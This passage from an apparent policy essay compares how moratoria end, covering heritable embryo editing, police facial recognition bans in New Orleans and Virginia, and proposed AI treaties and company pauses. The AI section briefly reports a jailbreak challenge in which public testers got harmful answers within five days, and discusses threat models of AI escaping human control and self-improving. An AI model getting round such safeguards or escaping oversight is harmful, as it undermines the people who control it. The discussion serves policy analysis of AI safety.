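In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*, Carolyn Riley Chapman, a bioethicist at New York University, thinks no such consensus can be reached, because some people regard every embryo as a person and would object to discarding the ones a clinic doesn't use, and even supporters of editing would disagree about which diseases are serious. Baylis replies that societies have reached consensus on such matters before, as with the prohibition on cloning people and the rule that scientists may not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

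The cloning example is weak evidence, because it is easier to agree to forbid something few people want than to allow something many people fear. The 14-day rule on embryo research is better evidence, because in many places people who see embryos as persons have lived with the rule while still opposing the research it permits. But that rule covers only laboratory research. Edited children could pass the changes on to their own children, so a society that changed its mind could not undo the effects of its decision. Baylis accepts that any consensus would be fragile and might have to be renegotiated.

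Xafis and colleagues want to abandon the requirement permanently for a different reason. In 2017 about 689 million people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and people struggling to feed their families have no time to debate embryo editing. Calling the outcome of that debate a consensus would hide their absence. This is a good argument against claiming that everyone has agreed, but it gives little reason to drop the requirement, since doing so would give these people no more influence.

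Some of the same researchers (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) propose in *Germline genome editing* an "informed adaptive consensus" among scientists, clinicians and other experts, which would change as evidence came in. Journals, funders and fertility clinics could enforce it by refusing to deal with anyone who ignored it. These experts could act faster than a parliament and would understand the evidence. But people whose careers depend on the answer would largely decide whether heritable editing is acceptable.

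The best argument for the consensus condition is that experts can measure a risk but can't settle how much of it is acceptable. Nor can they determine from safety data whether editing would turn children into commodities or divide people into genetic haves and have-nots. The Heinrich Böll Foundation accepts much of this argument, though it rejects the solution proposed by the condition's defenders. Critics have shown that the consensus condition lacks a usable test, but not that the safety condition is enough without it.

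Organizers of public discussions have mostly stopped trying to supply that test. A Dutch project held 27 public dialogues between 2019 and 2021. Its successor is meant to help people "agree and disagree more precisely", not to reach unanimity or a simple majority (Geuverink, Houtman et al., 2024, *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*). Its results will go to elected politicians, who will decide. Australian researchers have run a citizens' jury, and others have proposed a global citizens' assembly (*Malleable Morality*). Such groups can tell legislators which uses people would accept after hearing the arguments. They could become part of an exit condition if a law specified who convened them, what use they were judging and how large a majority they needed, but nobody has written such a law.

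### The 2025 call for ten more years

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) cites unproven safety, weak regulation and the lack of ethical consensus. Bruce Levine, a former president of ISCT, said scientists lacked the tools to make editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years".

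The organizations have been less clear about what happens in 2035. In November 2025 they said editing must remain off-limits until the world had robust governance, a compelling medical justification and safety data across generations (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) added that society must reach a consensus. Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Together, these texts imply that the moratorium would last at least ten years and then end only once every condition was met.

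Meeting the safety condition alone could take most of that decade. The organizations want data from several generations of monkeys or other primates, gathered over many years. A monkey edited as an embryo today might need four or five years to breed, so researchers are unlikely to see its grandchildren before 2035. Even then, the organizations say, it would be uncertain whether the results applied to humans, and the ethical concerns would remain.

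Medical justification is an unusual condition because it can become harder to meet as medicine improves. Each new treatment for living patients leaves fewer families who need an edited embryo. The organizations' members develop those treatments, and they openly worry that a scandal over edited babies would damage trust in their own work. Their interest is a reason for someone else to judge whether the need exists, though it doesn't make them wrong. Smith, the supporter of editing, points to couples who, though probably few, cannot avoid a disease by screening embryos, for instance because both partners have two faulty copies of the same gene.

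Private companies have made these questions more urgent. The November statement responded to news of commercial efforts to normalize heritable editing. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Cathy Tie's New York startup, Origin Genomics, aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. In June 2026, scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, which reduces the chance of mosaicism if the edit happens before the cell divides. The work alarmed other researchers, according to *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026). That month, Chemical & Engineering News reported in a headline listed by ISCT that base editing, a method that changes single letters of DNA, "fixes some mutations and creates others".

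### A halt that Congress renews every year

The United States has its own halt, which depends on neither of the summit's conditions. On December 18, 2015, about two weeks after the summit ended, a spending bill became law with a rider (an unrelated provision) that barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from using its funds to review any trial involving an embryo with a heritable genetic modification (Cohen and Adashi 2016, *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*).

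The rider also treats any such application as though the FDA had never received it (fiscal 2025 text, reproduced by ERLC, a Southern Baptist policy group, 2024). A drug trial can ordinarily begin 30 days after the company applies unless the FDA objects, so if Congress had only stopped the FDA from reading applications, trials might have begun by default.

The rider expires with each year's spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it. It doesn't mention safety, medical need or public opinion, so it sets no condition that evidence could meet. The expiry date gives the rider's opponents little of the advantage Gersen describes. The rider is a few lines in a bill that Congress has to pass to keep the government running, and its opponents still have to initiate any effort to remove it.

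In 2019, Sanford Bishop, a Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on the FDA's budget, left the rider out of the next year's bill, then accepted its return after hearing from colleagues. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, also accepted it, though she complained that it amounted to a "blanket denial" regardless of the merits of each case. Bishop had come to see the rider as a safeguard until the committees responsible for the subject acted (Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019)). Action by those committees would have been a process condition for lifting the rider, but nobody wrote it into the law. The rider appears again in the appropriations text for fiscal 2027, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

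Robert Aderholt, the Republican who introduced the rider, defended it in 2019 by saying that editing embryos had "too many unknowns", Scientific American reported. But the rider stops the FDA, the agency best equipped to assess those unknowns, from looking at a company's data. A better defense is that the FDA judges whether treatments are safe and effective, and has no procedure for asking whether the public finds them acceptable. If Congress simply dropped the rider, the FDA could judge whether the safety condition was met, but no official body would judge whether there was consensus. While the rider remains, no official body judges either condition, and no American regulator would be allowed to read Origin Genomics' safety research even if the company finished it.

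## Police facial recognition, accuracy and surveillance

A federal agency has tested facial recognition software for years and publishes the scores, whereas American regulators are not allowed to review safety data on edited embryos. Police use the software to identify people, typically by comparing a picture of a suspect with a database of mugshots. From 2019 onward, several cities, states and companies halted its use by police or its sale to them. Supporters of these halts objected mainly to the software's errors and to its use for surveillance. Better scores could answer only the first objection.

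### Wrong matches and right ones

One objection to police facial recognition was that the software misidentifies people, and some groups more often than others. Another was that accurate software, with enough cameras, would let a government find out where people had been, whom they had met and which protests they had attended. Improving the software weakens the first objection but strengthens the second, because more accurate software is better at tracking people.

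Facial recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. It can wrongly match photos of two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a false negative). Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that police search a database of a million mugshots 1,000 times, and the person they want is in the database in 500 of those searches. The software finds the right person in 98% of those 500 searches and wrongly names someone in 1% of the other 500. The police get 490 correct matches, 10 misses and 5 false leads. If members of one group are ten times as likely to be falsely matched, 500 searches for people in that group who are not in the database would produce 50 false leads, even though the software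 still finds 98% of the people who are in it.

Detectives often set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of faces for an officer to review. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) points out that the false positive rate is then 100%, because even a search for somebody who isn't in the database returns candidates. In the example, all 500 of those searches would return only the wrong people. An officer would have to reject every face, and research that Grother and colleagues cite finds that people vary widely in their ability to compare faces and are often poor at it.

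In the best-known mistake, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, after software matched an image from a store's security video to an old driver's license photo of him. To confirm the match, detectives had shown a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and the contractor picked Williams. A face search finds the people who look most like the suspect, so it also finds the innocent people a witness is most likely to choose by mistake. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021) counted several false arrests by May 2021.

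### What the federal tests found

In a 2019 study, Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, drawn from American mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. They compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

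False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photos, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photos matter. In the mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. When the software compared one photo with another, it falsely matched women two to five times as often as men.

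The study also tested searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, which is closer to what detectives do. False positives were more common for African American women, according to the agency's release, quoted in Price's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). But for a few developers, including the French company Idemia, the researchers detected no difference between groups in such searches, so unequal error rates were common but avoidable.

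A false match rate must be far below 1% to be low enough for searching a large database. NIST calculates the rate per pair of photos, so at 1% a search of a million mugshots would bring up about 10,000 strangers. The Security Industry Association (2020) stressed that only 4 of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a rate above 1% for any group, but this doesn't show that the other 112 were accurate enough for such searches.

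The software has improved since then. In slides that run to 2026, Grother shows "broad durable gains" in the algorithms of one Denver company, Rank One Computing, and warns that some customers may still be using old versions. NIST also publishes a table of error rates by age, sex and race for one-to-one comparisons (*FRTE Demographics*, updated March 2025). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest test of database searches, under a headline that presented them as proof of "leadership in trusted biometrics". A good score is a reason to trust the software to find the right face, but it isn't evidence that the people running the searches can be trusted.

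### Companies that stopped selling

Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to police in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The halt was to last one year, which Amazon hoped would give Congress time to pass "appropriate rules". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the next day that the company would not sell to American police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, who quotes both companies, says civil rights groups had been asking Amazon to stop since 2018.

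Congress had passed no such law when Amazon's one-year halt was due to end. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported that in May 2021 the company extended the halt "until further notice". Amazon gave no reason, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon to extend pause on police use of facial recognition*. The extension removed the one-year limit, the only definite part of Amazon's plan for ending the halt, since the company had never said what it would do if Congress passed rules it considered inappropriate.

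Microsoft's condition, a law grounded in human rights, was broader. Such a law could limit surveillance as well as errors, so it might answer both objections. But Microsoft would decide whether a law qualified, and its halt, like California's nuclear moratorium, depended on a step that only the federal government could take.

Neither halt settled either objection. The ACLU's Nathan Freed Wessler said in 2021 that the threats were "identical" to those of the year before, and the group wanted police to stop using the technology, whoever sold it. Most departments bought from lesser-known firms anyway, and a company that stops selling to police can't prevent competitors from taking its customers.

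### The New Orleans reversal

Cities could bar their own police from using facial recognition, whichever company supplied it. Boston and Portland had banned the technology by April 2021, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Virginia Lawmakers Ban Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2021). The article also lists California, whose moratorium covered only the technology's use in police body cameras and expired at the start of 2023.

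The New Orleans council voted unanimously to restrict facial recognition in December 2020. Mills (2025) recounts in *New Orleans Police Continue Using Facial Recognition Despite City Restrictions* that police there had used the technology since at least 2018, often bypassing the city's rules. In 2022, after violent crime had risen, the council loosened the ban at the request of Mayor LaToya Cantrell. The police chief had also pushed for the change.

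Rising crime made the software more useful to the city, but it didn't resolve either objection, because the risk of errors and the potential for surveillance stayed the same. The council dealt with some of the surveillance objection by lifting only part of the ban. Police could search still images after a crime, but they had to go through a state intelligence center and report to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*. Live searches of people walking past a camera remained banned.

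In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that the police had been receiving live matches anyway, for about two years. The alerts came from Project NOLA, a nonprofit with more than 200 cameras around the city. According to Bolts, it buys and places the cameras, keeps the list of wanted people and watches the footage from an office on a university campus. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April after the Post began asking questions (Axios, *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial*, 2025). The ACLU objected that the cameras scan every passing face, which they would do even if every match were correct.

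Project NOLA's director, Bryan Lagarde, says he was always open about the system. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), he explains that his group passes information to the police only when it reaches a certain level of detail, such as how often someone sells drugs, which drugs, and who is armed. This is meant to show restraint, and it would spare people from arrest on a rumor. But to learn how often someone sells drugs, the group has to watch that person over time, before the police have a case and without a judge's approval, which is much of what critics fear.

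After pausing the alerts, Kirkpatrick asked the council to change the rules. A draft ordinance would have allowed live searches for wanted people, missing people and suspects in violent crimes. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes the draft as authorizing the continued use of Project NOLA's system. The council put off its decision in September (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). A partial lifting works only if somebody checks that users keep to the permitted uses. In New Orleans a newspaper did the checking, and the police then asked for rules that would allow their existing practice.

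Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find particular victims or missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance, and a country has to pass its own law before its police can rely on the exceptions. The prohibition applies however accurate the software is. The exceptions still cover much of what the New Orleans police wanted, so the main protection is the advance approval, which nobody required of Project NOLA.

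### Virginia's 98% rule

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies* (2021) barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorized it, and specified what that statute had to contain. Departments would need exclusive control of their systems, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Virginia law bans local police use of facial recognition technology* (2021) reported. They would also have to keep the data confidential, and anyone who wanted access would need a warrant. These conditions covered privacy and control but did not mention accuracy.

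A year later the legislature authorized facial recognition without the warrant requirement, and instead required software that had scored at least 98% in the federal tests. Clearview AI, which has collected huge numbers of photos from social media, had hired six lobbyists to work on the change, according to a Virginia Mercury report cited in Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*.

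The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Surovell, argued that a warrant requirement was unworkable because police in Fairfax alone had used the technology more than 12,000 times. He also compared its use to a police lineup, for which officers need no warrant (Pope's *Despite some opposition, facial recognition measure moves forward* (2022)). Another supporter argued that the software merely saves officers from looking through hundreds of photos (Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022)). Police may not use a match to obtain a search or arrest warrant, so they need other evidence to get one.

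These are reasonable arguments for a tool that can also identify missing people and victims of trafficking. But a face search puts everyone in the database under review, not just the handful of people in a lineup. The 12,000 searches also support the other side, since a technique that one police force uses so often deserves more oversight than a rare one. Requiring other evidence might not have protected Robert Williams, because the Detroit detectives had a witness.

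The law partly addressed surveillance by prohibiting police from tracking an identified person in public in real time and from building a database out of live video. But it also let police identify a possible witness to a crime, one of the 14 uses listed in the Code of Virginia's *§ 52-4.5. Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*. If somebody broke a window during a protest, police could try to identify everyone standing nearby. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, a critique from Georgetown, points out that Virginia's bill lacked Washington State's express ban on identifying people because they had taken part in lawful activity.

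The accuracy rule covered less than its supporters implied. Insurance Journal and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a summary for prosecutors and police, both described it as 98% accuracy "across all demographic groups". The statute required 98% true positives on at least one relevant set of photos, plus "minimal performance variations" between groups. It didn't define "minimal", and Grother and colleagues had observed in 2019 that nobody had ever formally specified how large a difference people should tolerate.

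A true positive rate of 98% means a false negative rate of 2%, so the software misses the right person 2% of the time. The 2019 study, however, found the large differences between groups in false positives, which can lead to a false accusation. Grother and colleagues also noted that developers took part in the tests mainly to reduce their false negatives. Virginia therefore set a numerical limit on the error that vendors were already trying to reduce, and addressed the more dangerous one only through the undefined word "minimal".

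State purchasing officials had to turn this into a list of approved products. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) let an algorithm qualify by scoring 98% on five sets of photos in one-to-one comparisons, the kind a phone makes when it checks its owner's face, or on three sets in database searches. A product could therefore qualify without a passing score on the kind of search detectives run. For database searches, the officials used results at a threshold of zero. In the earlier example, software with a 98% score would put the wrong person at the top of the list in 510 of the 1,000 searches, including 10 where it missed the right person and 500 where the right person wasn't in the database.

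The officials' choice of threshold had a technical justification. NIST gives police investigation after a crime as an example of zero-threshold searching, since an officer reviews the results. But the result depends on the officer, whose judgment NIST's tests don't measure. The directive warned that fair results also require skilled examiners and sound investigation, and the law called for a second examiner to confirm each finding. The directive also told police to ask their vendor whether their algorithm was the one that had passed. The ACLU of Virginia (2022) complained that the federal tests didn't account for how police use the software in the field. The 2019 study partly supports this complaint, because it used no images from the internet or surveillance video and advised owners to test their systems on their own photos.

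Legislators still had understandable reasons for choosing the score. The tests already existed, vendors had already entered them, and the result was a single number that a purchasing office could check. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) called Virginia the first state to require federal testing for police software. Critics of the technology had also contributed, because much of the publicity had concerned racial bias, and a legislator who had heard mainly about errors could sincerely believe that a high score solved the problem. Nobody had a comparable number for surveillance. Legislators accepted evidence of accuracy in place of evidence about surveillance, and the score became the visible condition for lifting a restriction whose own conditions had concerned warrants and control of data.

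The legislature set the 2022 law to expire on July 1, 2026, and ordered a report, due in November 2025, on how accurately police had identified people of different groups. That report, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), had nothing to analyze because no department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. The state police also reported no use in those years. They dropped their software in March 2024 and ran no searches in 2025 (Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026)).

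The criminal justice department then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments and got 154 usable replies. Three departments had used facial recognition, so the official count of zero was wrong. Two of them had withheld their data to protect investigations, as the law allowed, and one didn't know it had to report. The ACLU of Virginia had warned in 2022 that police departments would be reporting on themselves. Among the departments that hadn't considered the technology, the most common reasons were a lack of money and never having thought of it. Only eight responses cited the state's policy or reporting rules. The lack of interest is surprising given Fairfax's 12,000 searches.

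The report therefore made no recommendations, and the law expired on schedule. Because the expiry date applied to the permission instead of the moratorium, supporters of police use needed a new vote. Campus police have been back under the 2021 wording since July, according to the Code of Virginia's *§ 23.1-815.1. Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*. The 2021 act imposed the same restriction on local police, so it should apply to them again. The revived text again requires a statute that includes a warrant requirement, and it doesn't mention test scores. A future legislature could still drop the warrant requirement, as the 2022 legislature did.

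## How proposed AI treaties and slowdowns would end

Virginia's legislators could borrow an existing test, but nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence would be safe. People who draft limits on advanced AI therefore have to describe the end of those limits more vaguely or leave it to others. Some have proposed treaties that could last for decades. AI companies have also delayed some of their own work, for narrower reasons, and they decide when those delays end.

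### A treaty with no end date

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn the superintelligence statement's single sentence into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council.

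The draft would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

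A limit on computing loosens by itself as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. To prevent this, the draft would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence. Enforcing the ban might mean interviewing researchers and tracking where they work.

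Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open but suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems with misaligned AI.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls limit the misuse and spread of AI.
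- A joint project, monitored globally, develops AI with due caution.

Scher and colleagues add that world leaders "may also wish" to require progress on particular problems, including unemployment, concentration of power and instability between countries. These are optional additions to a main list that includes extinction and misuse. They rank these problems lower because they think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment or an AI-assisted police state, but not a superintelligence that turned against it. Still, they expect leaders to want years to deal with the other problems if somebody solved alignment quickly.

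The draft's article on duration contains none of these conditions. It makes the agreement unlimited in length, and the council can amend it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in force after scientists had met every condition on the list. A government outside the council that had joined mainly because it feared unemployment couldn't stop the two countries from lifting the halt once they were satisfied about alignment. Such a government would need to have its condition written into the treaty before it signed.

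A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. It would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If credible evidence later showed that it was trying to build a superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its facilities or, as a last resort, attack them. Leaving the treaty would therefore not free a country from the halt, which is consistent with the belief that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. But a government that thought its survival was at stake seems unlikely to give up or disable its chips before leaving.

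### Four tests for an exit condition

Finke starts from a similar limit on computing power and asks how governments should decide to raise it. Finke imagines an agreement signed by the NATO countries and China, but not by some weaker states, and mostly discusses raising the limit in steps rather than ending the agreement altogether.

Finke surveyed agreements on warships, nuclear weapons, missile defenses, biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate, and found that none lists criteria that would end the whole treaty. Some have a time limit, such as the 15 years in the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arms. Their terms for ending mostly cover one country leaving before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The lack of criteria isn't surprising for something like biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But diplomats who wanted a temporary halt on AI would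 have no tested wording to copy for such criteria.

Finke judges a possible exit condition by four tests. Accuracy is whether the condition holds only when the risks have been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI try to block it. Verifiability is whether evidence that all the signatories trust can show everyone that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks. Finke expects a government without one to be more likely to cheat. Precedent is whether a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

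Finke ranks accuracy as most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would presumably care more about their freedom to leave an agreement. The table gives Finke's ratings.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
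|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

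Only "progress in preparedness" gets a high rating for accuracy. The term covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Governments could ask a council of experts whether ending the agreement would make human extinction within 25 years substantially more likely. Or they could require an AI system with a mathematical proof that it won't cause harm, or plans from each country for dealing with rapid job losses. Finke doesn't consider any of these enough on its own. A council would also have to weigh unemployment against the danger of AI escaping control, and a government that weighed them differently might reject the council's answer.

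Another candidate is a system that people can't trick into giving harmful answers. Finke gives a cautionary example. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one such system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had raised the limit after the first test would have relied on a result that held for less than a week in public.

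The medium rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke concedes that a quiet period under the limit is weak evidence of what would happen without it. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. The condition is more useful as a test for keeping the limit, because a series of serious accidents with weaker systems would be a good reason not to allow stronger ones.

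### Five years to decide what to ask for

Finke recommends the option in the last row of the table. Governments would limit AI at once and set up an organization to propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. After five years they would vote on its proposal. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

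Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which countries promised research before they knew what to restrict. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would put the restrictions first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. Governments could then watch how safety research fared under the restrictions before deciding what to require of it.

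Only the four-month notice period comes from a calculation. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data center for them. The fastest such facility so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free to act by the time the rival could begin training. Four months is short by the standards of other treaties, since only 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of that length or less. The calculation assumes that the signatory notices the construction on the first day. If its spies took two months to find the site, the rival could begin training two months before the signatory was free to act.

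Finke doesn't derive the length of the five-year pause or the two-year extension. Five years would give officials time to create the organization and gather some data. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about that length might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want an agreement that could last much longer. The extension has an even weaker basis, since governments that had failed to agree in five years wouldn't necessarily agree in seven.

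The default, which is that the limits end if the governments approve neither the conditions nor an extension, matters more than either number. Finke requires the governments' approval so that the organization can't impose conditions that are too lax or too strict, but the government most eager to resume development would only have to refuse both and wait. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the signatories could approve the next phase if unanimity seemed unlikely. This would reduce the problem if the subset left out the most eager government, but that government is probably the leader in AI, and the agreement would be of little use without it.

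Postponing the conditions is also a gamble. Finke does not rate this option for accuracy, the most important test in the ranking, because nobody knows yet what the conditions would be. But leaving the disagreement about the limit's purpose for later might be the only way to get a treaty signed quickly, and five years of shared research could narrow that disagreement.

Finke does specify what the conditions must cover: AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and "catastrophic societal developments". Extinction and security clearly fall under the first two. Jobs fit under the third, since Finke names rapid job displacement as something governments should prepare for. Finke doesn't mention liberty. A sudden AI-assisted coup would presumably count as a catastrophic development, but surveillance can grow a little each year without officials calling any single step a catastrophe. Drafters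 who wanted to protect liberty would need to name it and say how much surveillance is too much.

Concern for liberty is another reason to end such a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking AI chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, though they think an unrestricted race to superintelligence endangers freedom more. A civil libertarian could therefore support the halt at first and later want it lifted because of the inspections. People worried about extinction are less likely to change sides this way.

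### Company pauses

Companies have used a simpler exit. Since 2024, a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their own models. In the standard design, the company sets a danger threshold and names the control it will need once a model reaches it. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for instance, the company might need filters that reliably block such requests. A company that can't put the control in place stops developing or releasing the model until it can.

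A company can easily end a pause that is tied to one danger and one remedy. Someone who objected to the paused model because it would put translators out of work would have no say in whether the company resumed, since the company never claimed that the pause was about jobs.

The published frameworks are much looser than the standard design. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who would decide. Several companies judged their risks relative to those of competitors, so a company could resume work because another had released something just as dangerous, even if its own controls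 had not improved.

In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge in favor of more flexible responses. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

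The argument may be right about the effects of one company pausing alone. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a pause clause is worth little if the company removes it once pausing becomes expensive. Laws and treaties can also change, but the party they restrain usually doesn't make that decision.

Finke would like companies to turn their conditions for releasing a model into conditions that governments could use in a treaty. Current frameworks list what a company must do before it proceeds. A treaty would need a list that everybody accepted as enough, and saying that the listed steps are enough is a far stronger claim for a company to make about its own product.

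### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce several delays (Amodei, 2026). The delays end under different conditions, but news reports sometimes conflated them.

Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident prompted it, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

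Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause has no set end date and lasts until Anthropic decides that it has improved the filters enough.

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. The wait would end automatically for each model, although a government agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

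Each measure addresses specific harms. The training delay concerns the theft of model weights and models that pursue the wrong goals, which could in the worst case lead to extinction. The release pause concerns misuse by hackers and terrorists. The waiting period is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can understand it. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), also named "serious economic disruption" among the main risks of AI, but none of the conditions for ending the three measures depends on it. Anthropic could satisfy itself about theft, alignment and misuse in January and then train a model that displaced more workers than any before it.

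Amodei could fairly answer that a company can't fix unemployment by waiting six weeks, and that governments are better placed to deal with it. The September essay also argues that slowing down would give society more time to debate how to use AI. But the November measures end whether or not that debate has taken place.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a training run and already planned to spend the next weeks refining the result. Outsiders can't easily rule this out because they don't know the company's original schedule. Another reader replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators employee-like access, so they may be able to tell whether the delay was real.

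Amodei wants legislation to go further, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Under his proposal, a developer couldn't train or deploy a model that passed a set level of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. This rule resembles the company pause clauses, except that the government could enforce it. The economic risk would again have no separate threshold.

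### Longer pauses and the tools for them

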